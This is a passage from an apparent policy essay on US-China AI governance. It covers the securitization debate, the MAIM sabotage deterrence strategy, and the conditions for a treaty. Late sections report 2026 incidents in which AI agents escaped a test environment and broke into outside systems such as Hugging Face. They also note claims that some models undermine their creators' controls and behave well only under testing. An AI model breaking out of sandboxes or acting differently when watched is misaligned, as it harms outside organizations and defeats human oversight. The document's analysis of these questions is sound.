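The United States and China may also have had different motives for talking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more room to approve discussions. In 1946 the same kind of confidence made American officials less willing to bargain. Confidence could have both effects if a government that feels safely ahead is happy to talk but sees no need to concede anything. China is behind in chips, and Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump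 basks in summit pomp*, thinks Beijing wanted to stall and keep talking. Each side could then gain from a dialogue that never produced limits on AI, and Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

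## Objections to choosing between nation and humanity

The American AI Action Plan of 2025 was about winning a race, but it also called for testing whether AI models could help people make weapons. A critic of Sears could take this as evidence that appeals on behalf of humanity are unnecessary, because governments will deal with the worst dangers to protect their own citizens. Other critics distrust such appeals and ask who gets to speak for humanity. Both objections challenge the practical lesson, which readers may draw from Sears, that people who fear for humanity should keep AI away from national security officials and make their case on behalf of everyone.

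### National measures that protect other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who compared threat and risk language in American texts, also make a case for national action. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a virus could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic would also protect people in other countries.

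Governments that distrust each other can still share a motive, since each wants to remain the only body on its territory that can use force on a large scale. A small group with an AI-designed virus, or an AI system that nobody could control, would threaten that monopoly in Beijing as much as in Washington.

Even a measure aimed at a rival may help others. The United States could require AI companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China can't copy them. The same precautions would help keep the weights from criminals and terrorists.

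National action is also easier to start, because a government already has ministries, laws and budgets, while a treaty needs the consent of many governments. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that governments could first do what they can alone and then seek agreement on the rest. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, and say states gave these up for national security reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention.

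The precedent only partly supports this. Nixon did give up germ weapons before the treaty, largely because his advisers saw little military use for them, but the Soviet Union then expanded its own programme. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's claim that the American decision lowered the world's risk of biological attack is therefore doubtful.

The table compares several national measures. Its entries are rough judgements, not findings from their article.

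| National measure | Main benefit to the nation | Effect on other countries | Cost in the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking orders for synthetic DNA | Fewer man-made epidemics | Safer | Almost none |
| Limiting models' help with biology | Fewer man-made epidemics | Safer | Low |
| Guarding model weights | The rival can't copy them | Fewer copies for criminals, but a more secretive race | Low |
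| Stopping a model that may escape control | No disaster at home | Safer | High |
| A crash programme | A possible lead | More dangerous if rivals respond in kind | None |

Governments can take the first three steps without giving up much of a lead. Stopping a powerful model would protect other countries too, but great powers have usually refused to make that kind of sacrifice.

Loss of control also differs from terrorism because the danger can come from another government's laboratories. Suppose that two countries each have a 10% chance of losing control of an AI system, and that either disaster would kill people everywhere. If the two chances are independent, the total danger is 19%. If one country halves its own risk, the total falls to 14.5%, which benefits everyone. But that country still faces the 10% risk from the other one, and it may have fallen behind. The total can fall below 10%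 only if both countries reduce their risk.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that national security thinking can also do harm. Governments may turn AI into a weapon, spend ever more on the race and take fewer precautions. If one country came close to a decisive system, others might attack its data centres. They conclude that the outcome depends less on whom officials want to protect than on what officials see as the threat and how they respond.

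This is a useful correction to Sears, whose national security framing combines protecting the nation with treating a rival as the threat. Biden's 2023 order aimed to protect the nation but mostly did not treat a rival as the threat. The choice between nation and humanity may therefore matter less than whether officials fear the technology or the rival more.

### A rivalry that words did not create

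Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, would say that even this gives too much weight to how officials describe a danger. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so a government has to plan for what a rival could do, whatever the rival says. If China could use AI to disarm the United States, American officials would have to prepare for that even if no one had ever called China a threat, and talking about humanity instead would only leave them unprepared.

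*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from this realist view. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organized the 2023 extinction statement, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, ran Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, when the paper was published. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

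The realists are right that rivalry involves real military threats as well as rhetoric. The Soviet Union had a huge army in 1946 and a secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s, and neither would have disappeared if Washington had described the rivalry differently.

Weapons alone don't determine whom a government fears. Britain's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, yet no American government arms itself against Britain. Governments also misjudge what their rivals have, as Americans did over the "missile gap" and Soviet officials did over anthrax. In both cases, mistaken beliefs made a real rivalry worse, and a government trying to protect its nation added to the danger for everyone.

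### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think national fear could produce restraint. They oppose an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project, because rivals would see it as a bid for domination and try to stop it. They expect any country that tries to get superintelligence for itself to meet the same response, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

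Under MAIM, a government that saw a rival getting close would disable the rival's project. It might start with a cyberattack and, if that failed, fire missiles at a data centre. Each government would expect this and so avoid the most threatening projects. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack by destroying the other, but MAIM relies on acting before the rival finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

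The plan depends on several assumptions:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. The likeliest route to that position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and rapidly improve their successors. This could also lead to loss of control.
3. Governments understand the stakes and will act on them.
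4. They can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one early enough to stop it.
5. Sabotage works, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies that are easy to spy on.

Governments would also have to keep the standoff stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and how their responses would escalate. They would put data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them so heavily that sabotage became impossible. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for an eventual détente in which people develop superintelligence slowly and under supervision.

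This is nearly the reverse of co-optation, because Hendrycks and his co-authors use the rivalry to justify holding back. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, promotes the strategy as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership, and to guarantee a beneficial global future". The organization behind the extinction statement seems to have decided that Washington would listen more readily to an argument about national power.

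In the earlier inequality, sabotage reduces *F*, the loss from falling behind, because a country that is behind can still stop the leader. But the reduction may have to be very large. The official who saw the rival as an enemy raced because the comparison was 72 against 2. If nothing else changed, that official would hold back only if sabotage worked more than 97% of the time. In practice the required figure would be lower, because the official's own project would also face sabotage, so racing would gain less.

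### Where the sabotage plan could fail

Governments may not be able to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States could miss a similar advance. It could also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Because each government would know that the other might make this mistake, both would have a reason to strike first.

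Others doubt that the threat would deter anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states will act if a rival is building such AI, but it finds the proposed limits unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, note that a government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed.

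Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even if a determined rival kept racing. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is reasonable, but on their account sabotage would slow the race more than end it.

Researchers also disagree about whether any country could win decisively. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the plan in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that self-improving AI could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are wrong, a government could start a war to prevent a decisive advantage that no country was going to gain.

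Hendrycks and Khoja's general defence is that critics blame MAIM for the dangers of any race to superintelligence. Without agreed limits, governments would still spy on each other and might still attack, but with less idea of what the other side would tolerate. This is a good argument for choosing MAIM over an unregulated race, but a weaker one for choosing it over a treaty with inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think, however, that governments will accept inspections only after deterrence has given them a reason to.

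The history of atomic energy is discouraging for MAIM, under which governments would deliberately leave their most valuable laboratories open to attack. In 1946 Moscow feared that foreign inspectors would show American bombers where to strike. MAIM could also undermine the incident line that the United States and China agreed on in 2026, because an intrusion by the other side's AI agents would look less like an accident if both countries had announced that they would sabotage each other's projects.

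Sears's thesis is therefore too strong if it means that concern for national security always works against humanity. He may not have meant that, since Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, credits him with seeing that a nation's survival depends on humanity's. The thesis still holds in a narrower form. When officials see the rival as the main threat, they are unlikely to give up a lead to make everyone safer. MAIM fits this claim because it relies on force to prevent a decisive lead, rather than on anyone giving one up out of concern for humanity.

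### The dangers of speaking for everyone

In his 2019 essay "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials. A few murderous people could then ruin every large city, and ordinary policing would catch some of them too late.

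Bostrom argued that surviving such a discovery might require much stronger world governance and policing that could stop almost anyone, anywhere. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers and officials watch for signs of bomb-making. He didn't recommend building this now, and he acknowledged that it could help a tyrant. But it follows fairly naturally from his premises, because a government has a reason to watch everyone if any one of them could destroy civilization.

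Hobson and Corry call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical thinking about security may lead. Their objection also applies to Sears, because his proposal for existential security is itself a securitizing move. It requires someone to declare that humanity is in danger and decide which exceptional measures will save it.

Critics first ask who defines humanity. People have often defined it to exclude others, as when Europeans classed colonized peoples with nature and called them savages. Treating everyone as one endangered population also hides large differences between those who create a danger and those who suffer from it. For example, the most capable AI systems come from a few companies, mostly in two countries, but a disaster could kill people who had never used them.

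Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A government can say when a threat, such as a missile on a launcher, has passed. But the conditions that create risks, such as wide access to a powerful AI model, are countless and seldom go away. If governments use emergency powers against risks, they may never have to give those powers back.

A final objection is that the people deciding on behalf of humanity would be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. The interests of a few powerful countries could then be treated as everyone's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports this objection, since it invoked all mankind but let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. However, the treaty has probably also helped prevent nuclear wars, so an arrangement made in humanity's name can be unfair and still protect people.

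A moratorium on AI would raise the same problem more sharply. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI development. He wrote that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", including in a country that had not joined. He wanted to save everyone, and an airstrike might be justified if he was right about the danger, but the country under attack would have had no say in the rule.

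Abandoning the humanity framing would not remove this danger, though, because MAIM allows much the same airstrike in defence of one nation. Governments have also spied on their citizens for the sake of national security without mentioning humanity. And if nobody speaks for humanity, the companies and governments that build the most powerful systems still make the decisions, including how much risk other people should bear, so those decisions become no more democratic.

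A partial answer is to rely on ordinary law where it is enough. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a duty to report how a company trained and tested a powerful model resembles normal rules for medicines and aircraft, and can be adopted without declaring an emergency. But they think a system to register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Such a system is closer to what people who expect extinction want. Hobson and Corry's objection therefore applies mainly to measures strong enough to count as a success by Sears's definition.

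### Who gains from warnings of catastrophe

Bareis and colleagues raise a related concern that warnings of catastrophe shift power even without an emergency law. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 188 distinct works on AI and existential risk, and closely read the 81 that met their criteria. At least two team members reviewed each of the 81.

Bareis and colleagues found that probability estimates were very common and often weakly reasoned. One paper suggested that building on language models could cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make speculation look like measurement and turn the people who produce them into experts whom officials feel obliged to hear. Stories of AI suddenly escaping control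 add pressure by suggesting that little time is left to act.

Almost none of the papers discussed who owned the chips, data centres and companies that advanced AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues think this omission suits large AI companies. If people see an uncontrollable machine as the danger, they look less closely at the power of the firms building it, and those firms become the natural advisers on how to control it. Bareis and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone who warns of catastrophe has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

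This is a sensible question, but academic papers are poor evidence of who gained power in politics. Some of Bareis and colleagues' political examples point the other way. They write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to JD Vance, helped bring the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Vance dismissed such worries in his Paris speech, and his government revoked Biden's order. They also cite a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, but the state's governor rejected it.

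Bareis and colleagues suggest that worries about uncontrollable AI may be "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with people's actual ones. But the review covers research from before OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without permission in 2026. That incident is very far from extinction, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as pure speculation. Bareis and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask researchers to explain how a catastrophe would come about in a world of scarce chips, powerful companies and rival governments.

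### Sears's own doubts

Sears shared some of these worries. In September 2020 he sent Belfield an article about how white writers imagine the end of the world, and reflected that his own bibliographies consisted of "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He also thought that focusing on the far future could lead researchers to overlook people whose societies were already struggling to survive, including indigenous peoples threatened with genocide.

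He asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". He wrote that different communities might put different threats first and imagine different ways of dealing with them. Governments later did both at the Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI.

His explanation of why appeals fail mostly holds despite these doubts, because great powers can block joint action whether or not the people calling for it represent everyone. His verdicts are more open to challenge. Each assumes that a particular danger deserved an extraordinary response, and communities with other priorities might disagree.

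The doubts matter most for Sears's proposal that existential security should guide policy. If governments adopted it, they would need rules about who could declare an emergency, how other countries could challenge the decision, and when the exceptional powers would end. Sears thought making existential risk a global priority demanded "a truly global discussion". The UN dialogue on AI governance gives countries without advanced AI companies a place to take part in such a discussion, but it cannot limit what anyone builds.

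## Whether AI meets the conditions for agreement

The ten historical cases suggested nine conditions under which great powers agree to act against a common danger. Whether AI meets them depends on what the agreement would require. A *joint limit* would require the United States and China to stop training AI above some level of capability and to accept checks. A *misuse pact* would require each country to make its companies test new models and keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals, but both governments could keep building whatever they wanted.

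The ratings below are judgements based on evidence from 2025 and 2026. The last two rows are additions, drawn from the case of the ozone hole and the argument about technological lock-in.

| Condition | Joint limit | Misuse pact |
|---|---|---|
| The great powers give up little | Unmet | Partly met |
| No decisive lead is at stake | Unmet | Met |
| The great powers stay in charge of their own affairs | Partly met | Met |
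| A substitute exists or is in sight | Unmet | Partly met |
| Governments can detect cheating without exposing secrets | Partly met | Partly met |
| Powerful groups at home can live with restraint | Partly met | Partly met |
| The great powers are evenly matched and expect to stay so | Disputed | Disputed |
| Leaders believe the danger is real | Partly met | Met |
| Relations are good | Partly met | Partly met |
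| People can see the harm | Partly met | Partly met |
| The technology is not yet locked in | Partly met | Unmet |

The misuse pact better meets the conditions for agreement because it mainly restricts parties other than the great powers making it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better than the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

### Which danger the two countries agree on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety show how far Chinese and Western scientists agree. At their first meeting, near Oxford in 2023, they said that AI might pose an existential risk, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

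The signatories of a statement made in Shanghai in July 2025 said that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. They asked for red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate the checks. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organizers' own account, lists the signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, a researcher at Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

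The scientists changed their emphasis in London in April 2026, asking states to recognize a common threat from the spread of AI that can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological ones. According to Tsinghua IIIS's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they expected people with minimal technical capacity to gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, among the larger risks still ahead.

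This version should be easier for governments to accept. Audiences have usually accepted security claims more readily when the threat is a human enemy, and terrorists are an enemy that Washington and Beijing share. But a government can agree with everything in the London statement about terrorists and still race to build the most powerful AI itself.

The scientists' full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for AI systems whose hacking ability passes set thresholds to be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. The scientists wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. NTI, an American non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, have held unofficial talks on biology. Their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement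 2026* (2026) reports "significant agreement" on the biological risks facing both countries.

Chinese officials now also talk about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". At the 2025 conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that self-improving AI might escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the founding of China's AI safety institute a significant victory for a group of Chinese thinkers who had long warned of catastrophe, though the institute's influence within China was not yet clear.

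Xi's remark appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects encouraging quotations. MIRI wants an international agreement, so it had little reason to include discouraging ones. The only specific limit on China's own systems that any of the quoted officials offered was not letting AI control nuclear weapons.

The American president is less worried. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The two governments therefore seem to agree that powerful AI would be dangerous in criminals' hands, but not that it would be dangerous in their own.

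### The incidents of 2026 and the ozone hole

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Other cases soon came to light. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models and that Google confirmed some by Gemini. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and a coding platform in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

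Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said on 23 September that one of OpenAI's agents had hacked into a statistics website run by the country's public health scheme. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* says there is some doubt about whether the agent broke in or just read published information. It says the attacks on Hugging Face and on three organizations that Claude models compromised seem to have done no lasting harm.

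The number of incidents depends on what people count as one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refers to 80 known incidents involving OpenAI's models. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 confirmed attacks on outside organizations. One account of misbehaviour across several laboratories puts the total in the tens of thousands.

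The incidents did prompt governments to respond. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a court to make the company change its practices and surrender profits. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singled it out for a problem other laboratories share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said developers are liable for what they build.

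One of the strongest proposals came from a company. According to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, Anthropic offered Congress a bill that would let a court stop an AI model that threatened to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Congress is not known to have acted on it.

The response to the ozone hole went much further. When the hole was discovered, no treaty controlled CFCs, but within five years governments had agreed to phase them out completely. It is too early to rule out a similar effect from the AI incidents, since the first disclosure was less than five months old by early December. But the two cases already differ in two important ways.

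No single culprit caused the ozone hole, and lawsuits could not have fixed it. But a break-in by an AI agent looks like a familiar crime or negligence by a particular company, so officials can respond with lawsuits and fines. *Thinkable Review* supports this approach, arguing that politicians don't need to decide whether AI has "gone rogue" if they make the right people liable. That may be sensible, but it keeps such incidents within ordinary law and gives governments no reason to negotiate a joint limit.

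The other difference is that a rival could gain if a country held back on AI, which was hardly a worry with CFCs. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Their split is some of the most direct evidence so far for Sears's argument, because they had just heard about actual attacks.

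The laws also allow small warning signs to go unreported. According to Newsroom America, developers in California, New York and Illinois must report only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to disclose the attacks. A similar rule for the atmosphere would not have required anyone to report the ozone hole in 1985, when no one could show that it had hurt anybody.

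### What restraint would cost

The critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essays in 2024 also argued that a moratorium on the most advanced AI was more feasible than many people assumed. The argument had four main premises:

1. Building such AI would be so expensive that very few companies or countries could do it.
2. A moratorium would affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels.
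3. Progress might need a huge government programme, so states that held back would mostly be saving money.
4. No country had a decisive weapon yet, and neither side could be sure of winning a race to one.

The first premise, that only a few companies can build the most capable systems, still mostly holds. These systems need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and The Straits Times reports that Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. But even if only a few companies can build a model, its abilities can spread later, because nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer publishes them. A joint limit would need the consent of only a few builders, whereas a pact against misuse would also have to deal with everyone who can download what they release.

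The second premise also holds for ordinary users. If governments stopped the training of more powerful models, people could keep using existing ones, whereas a ban on coal would close power stations. Investors, AI companies and people waiting for benefits such as new medicines would bear the losses. Investors and companies are a small group compared with everyone who uses fossil fuels, but they have far better access to President Trump, who has said he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

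**The third premise holds less well than it once did.** The government programme never happened, but private companies have built much of the infrastructure anyway. A moratorium in 2024 might have meant forgoing a future expense, but now it would also mean giving up the return investors expect on money they have already spent.

As far as anyone knows, no country has a decisive AI weapon, so the first half of the fourth premise still holds. This makes agreement easier than in 1946, when the United States would have had to hand over bombs that the Soviet Union lacked. The second half is weaker, because Trump believes that his country is ahead "by a lot", just as American officials did in 1946. Whether he is right depends on what one measures. The best Chinese models have come close to American ones, but Chinese chips lag far behind, so the table marks the balance of power as disputed.

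Because AI has military value, states would give up more by limiting it. In February 2026 about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI endorsed a declaration on how to govern its use in war, but the United States and China both declined, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The critic thought that fear of war might favour restraint, since a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. That is a good reason for both sides to hold back, but neither government has so far cited it as grounds for limiting its own AI.

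The most capable AI has no substitute comparable to the new refrigerants. The Shanghai scientists called for research into systems that are "safe by design", which could become a substitute but do not exist yet. Under a pact against misuse, restricted access could serve as a partial substitute, because vetted scientists could keep using a model's biological abilities while the public could not.

The companies are less of an obstacle than the critic might have feared. Their leaders could not easily deny the danger after warning of extinction in 2023, and in 2026 some of them asked for a slower pace. The London scientists gave companies a commercial reason for caution, pointing out that the Chernobyl disaster still harms the nuclear industry. The armed forces have shown no similar interest in slowing down.

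### What inspectors could check

Many proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips like uranium, as a scarce ingredient that governments can track and withhold. But inspectors, like spies under MAIM, would find it easier to count chips than to monitor how they are used.

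Countries could also test finished models. The London scientists want the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to do this. But if the Shanghai scientists are right that some systems already undermine human control, a model might behave well only while people were testing it, a problem that inspectors counting warheads do not face.

In 2024 the scientists who met in Venice called for more money for verification research, which suggests that the methods were not ready. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their proposal to make market access depend on compliance with global standards. The ozone treaty used trade in a similar way, and it worked well. But losing a market might not so easily deter a country that expected AI to win it a war.

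Inspection could also expose secrets, as it threatened to in 1946. An inspector checking that a laboratory is not training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains permitted ones. Hatz cites Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, which found that countries could share complex safety technology only with close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

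For now, governments depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. American officials have far more access to OpenAI than a Chinese inspector would, yet they might not have known about the intrusions of May 2026 if outside researchers had not found them.

Some researchers conclude that the nuclear comparison is a poor guide. The critics whom Hatz reviews point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that companies lead its development, and that people still disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can teach us that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The differences matter most for inspection. Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied onto another computer, and a data centre has many innocent uses, like a vaccine factory that could also grow germs for weapons.

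Nuclear history is a better guide to the politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what would keep AI stable.

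Any inspection would also have to leave the two governments in charge. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out a powerful world body. A bilateral limit, with American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's data centres, would not place anyone above either government. Washington and Moscow accepted that kind of arrangement for missiles, but neither Trump nor Xi has proposed it for AI.

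### How far lock-in has gone

A joint limit would mostly affect future, more powerful AI, which people do not yet depend on even if they depend on current AI. The limit would therefore be easier to adopt now than after companies, hospitals and armies had reorganized around the next generation of systems. A misuse pact is already too late to undo the release of models that people have downloaded.

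Governments are trying to deepen their dependence on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a 2026 meeting. Governments were the only group to rank building their capacity first, while most others put safety first. The American representative emphasized adoption and economic growth. These priorities are reasonable for countries that fear missing out, but they will make later limits on AI harder to accept.

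The Collingridge dilemma therefore applies to AI in 2026. More people recognize the danger than in 2023, partly because of the incidents, but restraint has also become harder. The critic expected the objection that there was too little time for a treaty, and answered that governments had drawn up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year and that even a temporary pause would give them more time. But those talks failed, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union paused its bomb programme during them.
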